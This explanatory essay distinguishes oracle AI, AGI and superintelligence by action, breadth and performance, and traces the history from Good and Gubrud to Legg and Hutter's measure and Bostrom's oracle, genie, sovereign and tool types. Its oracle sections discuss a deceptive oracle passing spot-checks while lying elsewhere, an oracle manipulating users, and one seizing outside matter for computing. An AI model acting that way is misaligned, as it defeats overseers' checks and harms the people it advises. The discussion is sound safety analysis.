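# Oracle AI, weak AGI and superintelligence: what the terms mean and why the differences matter

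## Three separate questions: what a system may do, how broad it is and how good it is

An oracle is an AI system that affects the world only by answering questions. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system with roughly human-level ability across most cognitive tasks, and a superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all cognitive domains. "Oracle" describes what a system may do, whereas the other two terms describe how able it is. Writers often place all three on a single scale from chatbots to superintelligence, but "oracle" does not belong there, because a very able system might still do nothing except print text.

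Even works that set out to define the terms confuse them. *Oracle AI*, a wiki entry on the AI risk forum LessWrong, includes superintelligence in its definition of "oracle". El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, complain that the literature often uses "AGI" and "superintelligence" interchangeably, but they also treat "weak AI" as a synonym for "narrow AI", which is only one of its meanings. Most of the confusion goes away if one asks separately what actions a system may take, how wide a range of tasks it can do (its generality), and how well it does them compared with people (its performance).

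### The actions open to a system

*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that can place orders worth millions of dollars on its own. Both might have exactly the same knowledge of the market, but a person still has to place the trades that the first one recommends.

That adviser is an oracle. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) defines an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. The definition does not specify how intelligent the AI is. A related term is "tool AI", which means software that computes and displays results for a person to act on and does not itself pursue a goal. The two categories overlap a good deal but are not the same. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* sorts strong AI into oracles,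 genies, sovereigns and tools. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group summary of that part of the book, allows for an oracle that is a goal-seeking agent but can act only by answering questions, which would make it an oracle but not a tool.

In one usage among many, an agent is a system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, a survey of how researchers test such systems, find no standard definition. Even leading companies differ, with OpenAI stressing the independent completion of a user's tasks and Anthropic stressing a language model's control over its own process and its use of tools. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compare seven definitions from computer science. The widest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting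 on it through effectors. That includes a thermostat, and if printing a sentence counts as acting, it also includes chatbots and every oracle. A stricter definition in the same list, from Shavit and colleagues in 2023, requires actions that keep contributing to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance. Only a definition something like this one distinguishes an oracle from an agent.

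A system that only answers questions can still affect the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade a system's "efficacy" from E.0 to E.5, based on how much it can change its environment and what kind of environment that is. The environment may be simulated (such as a game), physical, or "mediated", where the system reaches the world only through people who read its output and act on it. A system that can only observe gets E.0. ChatGPT-3.5 without tools gets E.2 because its replies influence what people think and decide. AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, gets only E.1 because its moves change nothing outside the game.

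On their grid, an oracle with comprehensive influence on the world, all of it through human intermediaries, would get E.4, the same grade they give Waymo's driverless car. They offer the grades as rough heuristics, so the exact numbers don't matter much. Still, it seems right not to rank the oracle below the car, since a brilliant adviser whom a government always obeys could change more than a car can.

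Autonomy is how much a system does without a human deciding or approving each step. A system can have a lot of autonomy and little reach, or the reverse. A program that prepares bank transfers and waits for a clerk to approve each one has a long reach but little autonomy. AlphaGo has a lot of autonomy but little reach, because nobody approves its moves and they affect only the game.

### Generality and performance

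Many later writers start from the definitions of generality and performance in *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a paper from a group mostly at Google DeepMind that introduced a widely cited grid of "levels of AGI". *Position* defines performance as how a system compares with people on a given task, usually as a percentile of adults with the relevant skill. For written English, the comparison is only with literate, fluent adults. This is a demanding standard, since the same system would look far better against a random sample of people.

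Generality they define as the range of tasks on which a system reaches a target level of performance. So the definition of breadth already contains a bar for quality. Suppose that p(t) is the percentile of skilled adults that a system matches on task t. Then its generality at a bar b is

G(b) = (number of tasks with p(t) ≥ b) ÷ (number of all tasks),

and this share can only fall, or stay level, as the bar goes up. Imagine a system that matches the median skilled adult on 80 tasks out of 100, and the top tenth on only 15 of them. It is broad at b = 50 and rather narrow at b = 90, and nothing about the system has changed in between. Generality and performance are different questions, then, but nobody can answer "how broad?" without first saying "how good?".

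Researchers disagree about whether chatbots such as ChatGPT are AGI, in good part because they define AGI differently. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged ChatGPT and its rivals competent at some tasks, such as short essays and simple coding, and much weaker at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. They put the chatbots in the lowest grade of AGI. Two years later, El Louadi and Ben Romdhane still classed generative AI as narrow AI. They count a system as AGI only if it can do *any* cognitive task a human can, while Morris and colleagues ask for *most* and start their grades at the level of an unskilled person.

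There is also no agreed list of tasks for measuring breadth. Morris and colleagues include the ability to learn new skills but don't require physical work. They don't specify what share of the tasks a system must pass, though they think it should be very high, probably short of 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which scores rival definitions of AGI against a common set of criteria, gives the grid only partial credit on one criterion because it finds the step from percentiles to levels underspecified. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues more broadly that existing measures neither cover the full breadth of human cognition nor compare systems robustly with people. Placing a system on these two axes is therefore a judgement, and readers need to know what standard was used.

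*Weak AGI* is a first-generation AGI that passes some modest test of general ability but is uneven, and worse than good human experts at much that matters. *Superintelligence* (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) is extremely broad and extremely capable, though writers differ on where it begins. Morris and colleagues require a system to outperform every human across a wide range of tasks. A small margin would meet their definition, but the more usual one requires a large margin. *God-like AI*, the strongest form of superintelligence, is a system so far beyond humans in understanding and reshaping the world that they could not resist it.

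### Two senses of "narrow"

People call a chess engine "narrow" because it handles only one subject. An oracle is narrow in a different sense, because it only answers questions, though they may be about any subject. The abstract of *Thinking inside the box*, which is concerned with superintelligence, calls the oracle a "narrow approach" in this second sense. A reader who knows "narrow AI" only as the name for chess engines and spam filters could easily think this means an oracle is limited to one subject.

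A system can be narrow in its subject, in what it may do, in both or in neither. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins has one subject and only returns answers. A driverless car also has roughly one subject, but it acts physically by driving through traffic. A chatbot without tools can discuss any subject but can only talk, while the same sort of model with control of a web browser is narrow in neither sense. The two kinds of narrowness also restrict a system differently. A protein predictor can't manipulate its user, because manipulation is outside its subject. An oracle with general knowledge might understand manipulation very well, and limiting it to conversation would still leave it a way to manipulate the person it talks to.

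### Five systems on the three axes

The performance entries for the existing systems below follow Morris and colleagues' grading, and the action and generality entries for the chatbot and the software agent follow Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. All these entries describe the named systems as of 2023 to 2025. The last row is hypothetical.

| System | Actions open to it | Generality | Performance against humans |
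|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine (Stockfish) | Picks moves inside a game | One game | Better than every human |
| Protein-structure predictor (AlphaFold) | Answers only | One scientific task | Better than the top scientists |
| Chatbot without tools (ChatGPT-3.5) | Answers only | Many subjects | Uneven; near an unskilled person on most tasks |
| Software agent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools) | Operates a browser and other software | Many subjects | Uneven; still in the lowest grade of AGI |
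| Superintelligent oracle | Answers only | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Far better than the best humans |

Three of the five rows are "answers only", but the systems in them differ widely in breadth and skill. AlphaFold is superhuman at one task, ChatGPT-3.5 was mediocre at many, and the imaginary system in the last row is superb at nearly all of them. An oracle can therefore be weak or superintelligent. *Superintelligence 15* reports that Bostrom's example of a narrow superintelligent oracle is the pocket calculator.

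The chatbot and the software agent differ mainly in what they may do. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give them the same grade for generality, G.3, but different grades for efficacy, E.2 and E.3. Those are two different models, but a developer can also change what a single model may do without retraining it, for example by connecting a chatbot to a browser and a payment system. The chess engine is a small oracle when it only suggests the best move in a position, and a developer could connect it to a playing site so that it makes the moves itself. A model's generality and most of its performance depend on how developers built and trained it, while its available actions depend largely on how someone has set it up. The separation is imperfect because tools also improve performance, as when a calculator makes a chatbot better at arithmetic.

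Morris and colleagues think an AGI need not be an agent, because people might build one and choose never to let it run autonomously. OpenAI's 2018 charter instead defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under that definition, a system that only answers questions could not be AGI, however much it knew.

A better objection than a rival definition is that much cognitive work consists of doing things over time. Running a research project means placing orders, noticing odd results and changing the plan, and a system that can only describe these steps has arguably not shown that it can carry them out. Morris and colleagues partly answer this objection by judging a system on its potential rather than its deployment. They ask whether it could do the task if someone let it, which a tester can find out in a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment)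 without giving the system any lasting power to act. That seems enough to keep AGI and agency separate as concepts, but they are still related in practice. Morris and colleagues themselves expect higher levels of autonomy to work well only in more capable systems.

### "Weak AI" and "oracle" in other fields

The words "weak" and "strong" already had other meanings in discussions of AI. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle used "weak AI" and "strong AI" to name two claims about minds. Weak AI is the claim that the computer is a powerful tool for studying the mind, because it lets researchers state and test their hypotheses more rigorously. Strong AI is the claim that a computer with the right program really is a mind and literally understands things. Searle had no objection to weak AI but thought strong AI was false.

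Searle's argument is the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with an English rule book that tells him how to match one set of Chinese symbols to another by shape alone. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to hand back answers that any native speaker would find perfectly good. He still understands no Chinese, but he has done everything a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. His best-known critics reply that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rules and paper does understand. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head, so that he contained the whole system, and he would still not understand Chinese.

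Whoever is right, the quality of the answers is the same, so Searle's distinction does not belong on any of the three axes. One could accept his whole argument and still expect superintelligence, in the form of a machine that outperforms everyone at everything without understanding any of it. Morris and colleagues set strong AI aside because scientists have no agreed way to find out whether a machine is conscious. The "weak" in "weak AGI" is unrelated to Searle's distinction and means only that the ability is modest.

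"Oracle" has an older meaning in the theory of computation, where it is an imaginary black box that gives the right answer to any instance of some fixed problem in a single step. The problem may even be one that no program can solve, such as the halting problem, which is to decide for every program and input whether the program will ever stop. Theorists use the box to ask what else they could compute if they had the answers to that problem. An oracle AI, by contrast, would be an actual program, and it could be slow, mistaken or misleading. A reader's comment under *Oracle*, an entry on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, fairly objects to the borrowed term for roughly this reason. Morris and colleagues use a related term, "oracular abilities", for one of the skills a superintelligence might have. They mean making very good predictions from large amounts of data, which an agent could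 do as well as an oracle.

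## Ultraintelligence, AGI and a formal measure of both (1965 to 2007)

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". This is an older name for a demanding version of superintelligence, because the machine must far outperform the best human at every intellectual activity. The definition covers only ability, not whether the machine acts in the world or just answers questions.

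### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Good used his definition to argue that one such machine would lead to far better ones. The argument has four steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design machines better than itself.
4. Those machines could do the same in turn, which would produce an "intelligence explosion" and leave human intelligence far behind.

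He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

The first two steps show only that the machine is a better designer than any human. The third also requires that better machines are possible and that the extra skill is enough to find them. That seems plausible, since it would be an odd coincidence if human engineers had built the best possible machine at the first attempt.

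The fourth step is weaker because it depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, and each later gain is half the previous one, with all gains measured against the first machine. The gains are then 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, and their total never exceeds 20%. If each gain is at least as large as the last, there is no such ceiling. Good thought the explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but his four steps give no reason to expect the second pattern rather than the first. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane still called the explosion theoretical and empirically unvalidated in 2025. They also define "ultraintelligence" to include the ability to improve one's own architecture, so they assume by definition something that Good tried to prove.

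The first step, on the other hand, is stronger than the argument needs. A machine that was better than every human at designing machines would be enough, even if it were bad at poetry and diplomacy. Good's earlier versions of the argument required less. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one. Good (1962) began with a machine that has the latent intelligence of a small lizard. He guessed that engineers who could build that could also build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, at many times the expense, and then "the baby Newton" for a little more money. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. If Good was right, an explosion could begin well before any machine met his 1965 definition.

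His conclusion held only if the machine was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good was imagining a machine that gives advice, much as an oracle would. But a machine that gives honest advice about its own control is already fairly well under control, so Good was assuming much of what the advice was supposed to achieve. In 1959 he had been blunter about the danger, saying that the outcome might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings. By 1965 he thought that human survival depended on building the machine early.

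*The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge reprinted by The Decoder, quotes Good's view that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to be built in the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but his guess that the first one would probably contain "vast artificial neural circuitry" was better, at least if the neural networks behind today's leading systems are a step towards such a machine.

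### Where "artificial general intelligence" came from

Good had no word for a machine that merely matched people. Mark Gubrud, a Maryland researcher, used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security*. He defined the "advanced" form as AI systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and are usable in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. His examples include organising a mine, piloting an aeroplane and planning a battle. The systems did not have to resemble the brain, be conscious, or have any competence that their job did not require.

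Gubrud cared about replacing people because he thought people limited how fast a country could arm. Weapons engineers get tired and go home, and soldiers resist being sent into senseless wars. A fully automated military would have neither weakness, and its commanders could order it into action "without delay or resistance".

He also expected that a machine which reproduced human intelligence would probably surpass human capability straight away, because it would never need a break and would have direct access to fast calculators and databases. Its owners could copy it without educating each copy for twenty years, and network the copies to work on a single problem. Gubrud's "AGI" therefore starts at human level and has no upper limit, so it includes most of what people now call superintelligence.

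The phrase did not catch on until other people arrived at it independently. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about attempts to build AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond, and they needed a title. Goertzel recalls in an interview, *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (Muehlhauser, 2013), that he had privately called the subject "real AI" but thought this too edgy for a cover, since narrow AI is also real AI in its own way. He emailed friends for suggestions, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel thought it lacked pizazz but liked it better than the other suggestions. He learned about Gubrud's paper only later.

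The obvious alternative was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using at the time. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for avoiding it. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed a needless insult to the builders of systems like the chess computer Deep Blue, and Searle had already given "strong AI" a meaning in philosophy. "General intelligence" also recalled the *g* factor, the common ability that psychologists think IQ tests measure. Goertzel also saw a problem with "general", because every real system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

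Goertzel remembers the book's date as 2005, while IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* gives 2007. *Artificial General Intelligence or AGI* (2024) dates the term itself to 2007, which is ten years too late.

The same article quotes the book's introduction, where Goertzel and Pennachin describe AGI, "loosely speaking", as AI that can solve a variety of complex problems in a variety of contexts and that has "a reasonable degree of self-understanding and autonomous self-control". Gubrud had required neither self-understanding nor autonomy, and he worried partly about how reliably his machines would obey. An oracle could therefore do some of the work on Gubrud's list, such as analysing intelligence data, but Goertzel and Pennachin's definition would arguably exclude it, as OpenAI's charter later did.

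Goertzel also wanted money and collaborators for his own projects, and he told Muehlhauser that many researchers had AGI ambitions but hid them to protect their reputations. He and the futurist Bruce Klein organised a workshop in Bethesda in 2006, and an annual conference began in Memphis in 2008. Goertzel kept these meetings neutral about methods, so that "AGI" named a goal people could pursue by any method. That probably helped the term to spread, but it left the goal rather loosely defined.

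### Legg and Hutter's measure

Legg then worked with Marcus Hutter, a machine learning theorist, on a precise definition of intelligence. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) collected definitions from psychology and AI and reduced them to one sentence, which defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then expressed each part of that sentence mathematically.

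They define an agent as anything that receives signals and sends signals back. This is the wide sense of the word, which includes oracles. The environment is whatever the agent exchanges signals with. At each turn, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1, and the agent replies with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can.

Their example is a game with two coins. The player guesses how many heads will come up and gets a reward if the guess is right. With fair coins the best strategy is to guess one every time, which is right half the time. A more intelligent player keeps count and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased.

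To score an agent in one environment, Legg and Hutter had to decide how to weigh early rewards against later ones. Suppose one agent quickly learns to get 0.9 per turn. Another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and gets 1.0 per turn after that. After 100 turns the explorer has 36 points to the first agent's 90 or so, but after 1,000 turns it is ahead. Legg and Hutter didn't want a definition with an adjustable setting for patience, so they admitted only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Each environment then determines how much reward is available early and how much later.

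The full measure is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- Υ(π), where Υ is the Greek letter upsilon, is the score of the agent π.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and whose total reward stays within 1. The environments may involve chance.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1.
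- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes μ. Its usual name is Kolmogorov complexity.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment, and it halves with every extra bit.

The more pattern something has, the smaller its K. A short program can print a string of a trillion zeros with a loop, so the string's K is small. The shortest program that prints a long random string is usually about as long as the string itself, so its K is large.

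The environments need weights because E is infinite, and giving them all equal weight would not produce a finite total. Legg and Hutter favoured simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. IQ tests already reward this preference. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 says 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also gives 2, 4, 6 and 8 for k = 1 to 4, but its next value is 58, which an examiner would mark wrong only because the rule behind it is more complicated.

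Simple in this sense does not mean easy. An environment that behaved in very intricate ways but gave the full reward whatever the agent did would be both complex and trivially easy.

The measure ranks some basic agents sensibly. Deep Blue plays chess superbly but can do nothing else, so almost all of its score comes from one small term of the sum. A crude program that records which action followed which observation, and repeats whatever has earned the most reward, scores higher than Deep Blue because it picks up simple patterns in a great many environments. A program that records the last two steps scores higher than that, and one that also plans two steps ahead scores higher still.

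### AIXI, the agent at the top

Hutter had already described AIXI, the agent that gets the highest possible score. AIXI starts by treating every environment in E as a hypothesis about where it is, weighted by 2^(−K). After each observation, it shifts weight towards the hypotheses that predicted what it saw. It then works through every possible future under every remaining hypothesis and picks the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter cite proofs that AIXI's performance approaches the optimum in any environment where a general agent's performance can do so.

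Nobody can build AIXI, because no program can compute K for every input, and even with K supplied, searching through possible futures would take hopelessly long. For the same reason, nobody can calculate an agent's exact score. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition is different from a test. For example, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although they can only check for some patterns. If they defined randomness by a fixed list of checks, someone could write a patterned sequence that passed all of them.

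A practical test would have to use a sample of environments. Legg and Hutter suggest generating random programs to serve as environments, running the agent in each one and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, worked on building such a test and acknowledged that it was not straightforward.

### The choice of reference machine

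The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter measure K on a fixed universal computer, which they call the reference machine, and a different machine may give different lengths. A toy case with two environments shows how much the choice of machine can matter. Agent A has an expected reward of 0.9 in the first environment and 0.1 in the second, while agent B has expected rewards of 0.6 and 1.0.

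| Complexities | Weights | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First K = 2, second K = 5 | 0.25 and 0.03125 | 0.228 | 0.181 |
| First K = 5, second K = 2 | 0.03125 and 0.25 | 0.053 | 0.269 |

A is the more intelligent agent on the first machine, but B is five times as intelligent as A on the second, though neither agent's behaviour has changed. A leads by 0.3 in the first environment and B leads by 0.9 in the second, so A ranks higher only if the first environment has more than three times the weight of the second. In whole bits, this means the first environment's program must be at least two bits shorter than the second's. The ranking therefore depends on a difference of a couple of bits in program length, which can change with the programming language.

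Jan Leike and Hutter took up this objection in 2015, but Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that changing the reference machine can change the relative intelligence of agents. This concession is hard to reconcile with their claim in the same paper that the measure does not depend on "any subjective criteria".

Legg and Hutter's first reply is a theorem. Any universal computer can imitate any other with a translation program, so changing machines lengthens K by at most the length of that program for every environment. This limits the effect of changing machines, but not by much, because a translator of c bits lets each weight change by a factor of up to 2^c, and a factor of 8 was enough to reverse the result in the table. They also propose allowing only very simple machines, which would rule out one rigged to favour a particular agent. They admit that nobody had found an elegant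 way to choose the right machine.

Legg and Hutter's remaining reply is that they expect switching between simple machines to make little difference to highly intelligent agents that cope with a wide range of environments. This is their most useful reply, because it helps to separate comparisons that hold whichever machine is chosen from those that don't. In the toy case, an agent with an expected reward of 0.95 in the first environment and 1.0 in the second would beat both A and B under any weights, because it is at least as good as each of them everywhere and better somewhere. When two agents have different strengths, as A and B do, the weights determine which one scores higher. Most comparisons between people and present-day AI systems are of this second kind, so the objection is serious for the cases that people argue about.

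Another objection is to Occam's razor itself. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects simplicity as a reason for the weights. Even without the razor, though, some environments would have to count for more than others, and whoever chose the new weights would have to defend them.

### Human level as one point on a scale

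The formula doesn't refer to people. An agent that acts at random scores near the bottom, AIXI scores highest, and humans are somewhere in between. Legg and Hutter don't know where, but they suspect that people might not score especially high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for information from the human senses.

On this measure, AGI and superintelligence differ in degree. The formula has no jump at the point where a system matches a person, and a system that reaches that point can still score higher. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, uses the same continuum to discuss what might come after AGI. The top of the scale depends on the choice of reference machine, because AIXI uses the same weights as the measure and a new reference machine would change AIXI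 too.

A single score also leaves out part of what the words ordinarily mean. A superintelligence must exceed people in virtually all domains, but an agent can get a high total by making up for weakness in some environments with strength in others. The measure does not capture most of the advantages that Gubrud listed. It counts turns, not seconds, so a faster copy of the same agent gets the same score. Each of a million copies working separately also gets that score. A country that ran a million tireless copies of a human-level machine might change enormously without having any single machine that scored above a human.

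## The oracle, a system that only answers questions (2008 to 2014)

Legg and Hutter scored an agent on what it could achieve using any action available to it. Around the same time, people worried about superintelligence were discussing whether to build a very capable system that could only answer questions. LessWrong credits the name "Oracle AI" to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, and by August 2008 the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was writing that someone proposed the idea "every now and then".

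In *Thinking inside the box*, Bostrom and his Oxford colleagues Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg define an oracle as a system that does not act "except by answering questions", which means that answering counts as a way of acting. The definition does not specify how the system finds its answers or whether it has goals while doing so, and much of the argument about oracles has been over those two points.

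Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom saw no strong reason to think that AI would stop at the human level. A superintelligent system would have great power to direct the future, and it might do so according to flawed goals. Researchers had found the general problem of preventing this considerably harder than they expected, which is why the three were interested in oracles. Restricting a system to answering questions does not correct a flawed goal, but it does reduce the number of ways the goal can cause harm. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

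### Bostrom's four types

In his 2014 book, Bostrom compared the oracle with three other kinds of system, which he called the genie, the sovereign and the tool.

| Type | What it receives | What it outputs | When it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | A question | An answer | After each answer |
| Genie | A high-level command | Actions that carry out the command | After each command, to wait for the next |
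| Sovereign | A broad objective, possibly a very long-range one | Whatever actions serve the objective | At no set point |
| Tool | Data and a problem | A result for a person to use | Usually when the calculation ends, though the definition doesn't require it |

Suppose a government wants fewer road deaths. An oracle could list the junctions most in need of rebuilding. A genie could rebuild the ten worst and then wait for another order. A sovereign told to keep road deaths low might go on redesigning towns for fifty years without another order. In this example, the three types differ mainly in how often a person decides what happens next.

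The tool also differs from the other types in that it pursues no goal. In *Superintelligence 15*, Katja Grace therefore suggests sorting the types on two axes: how far a system pursues preferences and how much say people keep in what it does. Her "autonomous tool" would continually read scientific papers and produce accurate, engaging science books, without trying to bring about any particular result. It would run without supervision but would not be an agent in the goal-seeking sense. Grace also points out that a sovereign need not be powerful, since an AI that held an ordinary office job and managed its own work would be one.

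The types can imitate each other. A genie that receives only questions behaves like an oracle, and Arbital classes oracles as a subtype of genie. Someone could also ask an oracle for step-by-step instructions and follow them, or ask it for a genie's source code and run that. Bostrom concludes that the types could ultimately achieve much the same things but allow different precautions. An oracle needs only a channel for text, so its builders can seal off everything else, whereas a genie needs machinery and materials to do its job. Bostrom doubts that giving a system such access is worth it when people could ask for a blueprint, inspect it and build the thing themselves.

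One could also make a genie describe the likely outcome of a command and wait for approval. Grace objects that the outcome may be enormous and complicated, so the genie has to summarise it and identify which details would bother the user. If it is wrong about what people value in ways it hasn't identified, the summary may omit the detail that would have made the user refuse. An oracle's plans have the same problem, because a person who reads a plan before carrying it out also depends on the description.

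Even so, the oracle is not the safest type in every respect, because whoever controls one could misuse its answers. This danger is separate from anything the system itself might do.

### Oracles for one subject and oracles for all of them

Bostrom's example of a pocket calculator shows that superhuman answers alone don't make an oracle dangerous. The calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but harmless, and it has no information about people or computers and no way to represent them. An oracle that could answer questions on any subject would need a detailed model of the world, including the people who read its answers.

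Arbital's example of a limited oracle is a system that reports whether a theorem has a proof in standard set theory. The entry suggests that people might be able to build this system safely, but that nobody can see how to use it "to save the world". Restricting an oracle to a narrow subject makes it safer largely because people can no longer ask it the questions they most want answered.

An oracle can also be restricted in the form of its answers. One limited to "yes", "no" or a probability can still cover every subject, so it needs the same broad knowledge as one that writes essays, but its short answers leave less room for manipulation.

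Another advantage of mathematics is that answers are often hard to find but easy to check. A simple program can verify each step of a proof that no human could have discovered, so mathematicians could use an oracle they didn't trust at all. For questions whose answers take a lot of work to check, Bostrom suggests checking a random sample. If 5% of an oracle's answers were wrong, the chance that 50 randomly chosen answers would all be correct is about 8%, so a sample with no errors is fairly good evidence about the rest. But this works only for questions that someone can check, and a deceptive oracle could answer those correctly while lying about the others.

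The most general oracle could answer anything a person can type. Yudkowsky points out that one could ask it for the code of an AI that always does the right thing. An oracle able to answer that correctly would contain a solution to the problem of giving an AI good goals, which its builders had hoped to avoid by building an oracle.

### Does finding an answer require a goal?

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that an AI would need goals even if it only answered questions, which some people had denied. Nearly every possible reply to a hard question is wrong, so a system that reliably produces the right one must select very strongly among possibilities. Yudkowsky calls any process that does this an optimisation process. The system must also select which information to gather and which methods to use, and it may have to improve its own code to become superintelligent. The goal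 of answering questions therefore leads to subgoals of gaining knowledge, choosing methods and improving itself. Yudkowsky thinks a process this powerful would be frightening to be near unless it shared human values.

He thinks people have the opposite intuition because answering feels easy. Someone who asks for the time and hears "7:30" doesn't think of the other person as pursuing a goal. But that person had earlier wanted a watch, earned the money for it and learned to read it, all of which helped make the answer possible.

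Yudkowsky didn't say that nobody could build an oracle. He said that the instruction "only answer questions" hides a hard problem, and he illustrated this with a proposal he had heard. The proposal was to give the AI infinite negative utility for any effect on the world other than its conversation with the programmers. A running computer moves electrons and perhaps spins a hard drive, and these have tiny gravitational effects on everything nearby. Every option therefore has some probability ε > 0 of a forbidden effect, and its expected utility is

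(1 − ε) × u + ε × (−∞) = −∞,

however good u is. All options tie at minus infinity, so the rule gives no guidance. A finite penalty would avoid the tie, but then someone would have to specify which effects count, and that was the part the proposal was meant to make unnecessary.

The step from selection to goals is weaker. Yudkowsky is right that good answers require selection, including selection of what to compute next. It doesn't follow that the system has aims about the world. Take A* (pronounced "A star"), a standard method for finding routes. It keeps a list of half-finished routes and always extends the one with the lowest value of

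f = g + h,

where g is the distance covered so far and h is an estimate of the distance left. On a long journey the program selects what to compute thousands of times. But the only things it ranks are routes on a stored map, and it ranks them only by length. A faster processor would help it finish sooner, yet "get a faster processor" is not one of its options, and nothing in the program represents the fact that it has a processor.

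For selection of this kind to amount to aims about the world, three more things must hold:

- The options include steps with effects outside the calculation, such as renting more servers.
- The system has a model that can predict those effects.
- It selects steps because of the effects it predicts.

The LessWrong entry gives a much more alarming example than route-finding, in which an oracle converts all the matter outside its box into computing hardware to answer a question more accurately. This could happen only if all three conditions held. A general superintelligent oracle would almost certainly meet the second, because it couldn't answer questions about the world without such a model. Whether it met the other two would depend on its design, so the argument from selection alone doesn't settle whether it would act this way.

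Bostrom still worries because designers may not know what options a powerful search includes. He describes an experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects designs, had to produce an oscillating circuit without a capacitor, a part such circuits normally need. It succeeded by using the tracks on the circuit board as an aerial to pick up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory. The researchers at first thought the design shouldn't work.

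The algorithm found the trick, without any desire to listen to the computers, because the experimenters tested each candidate on a real board in a room where those signals were present. It could not have found this solution in a simulation that left out the neighbouring computers. The case supports Bostrom's point about unforeseen options, but it also suggests that how candidates are tested matters a great deal. An oracle that tests its answers only against stored data has fewer ways to exploit the world than one that learns from how people react.

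### Karnofsky's tool and Yudkowsky's reply

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained at length why GiveWell did not recommend donations to the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) complained that the institute assumed any AGI would be an agent.

Karnofsky's counterexample was Google Maps. It scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. Karnofsky saw no reason such a program would deceive anyone, because it isn't built to maximize anything that increases when users follow its directions.

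He described tools and agents as two-step programs with the same beginning:

1. Calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D.
2. An agent then carries out A. A tool instead displays A, along with its likely consequences and other actions that scored well.

If programmers can separate the two steps, they can leave out the instruction to act. Karnofsky thought this was possible for nearly all existing software. For example, IBM's Watson played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, but it could just as well have listed its best answers with a score beside each. He expected AGI to work the same way by default. Yoshua Bengio expressed a similar hope in his 2025 "Scientist AI" proposal.

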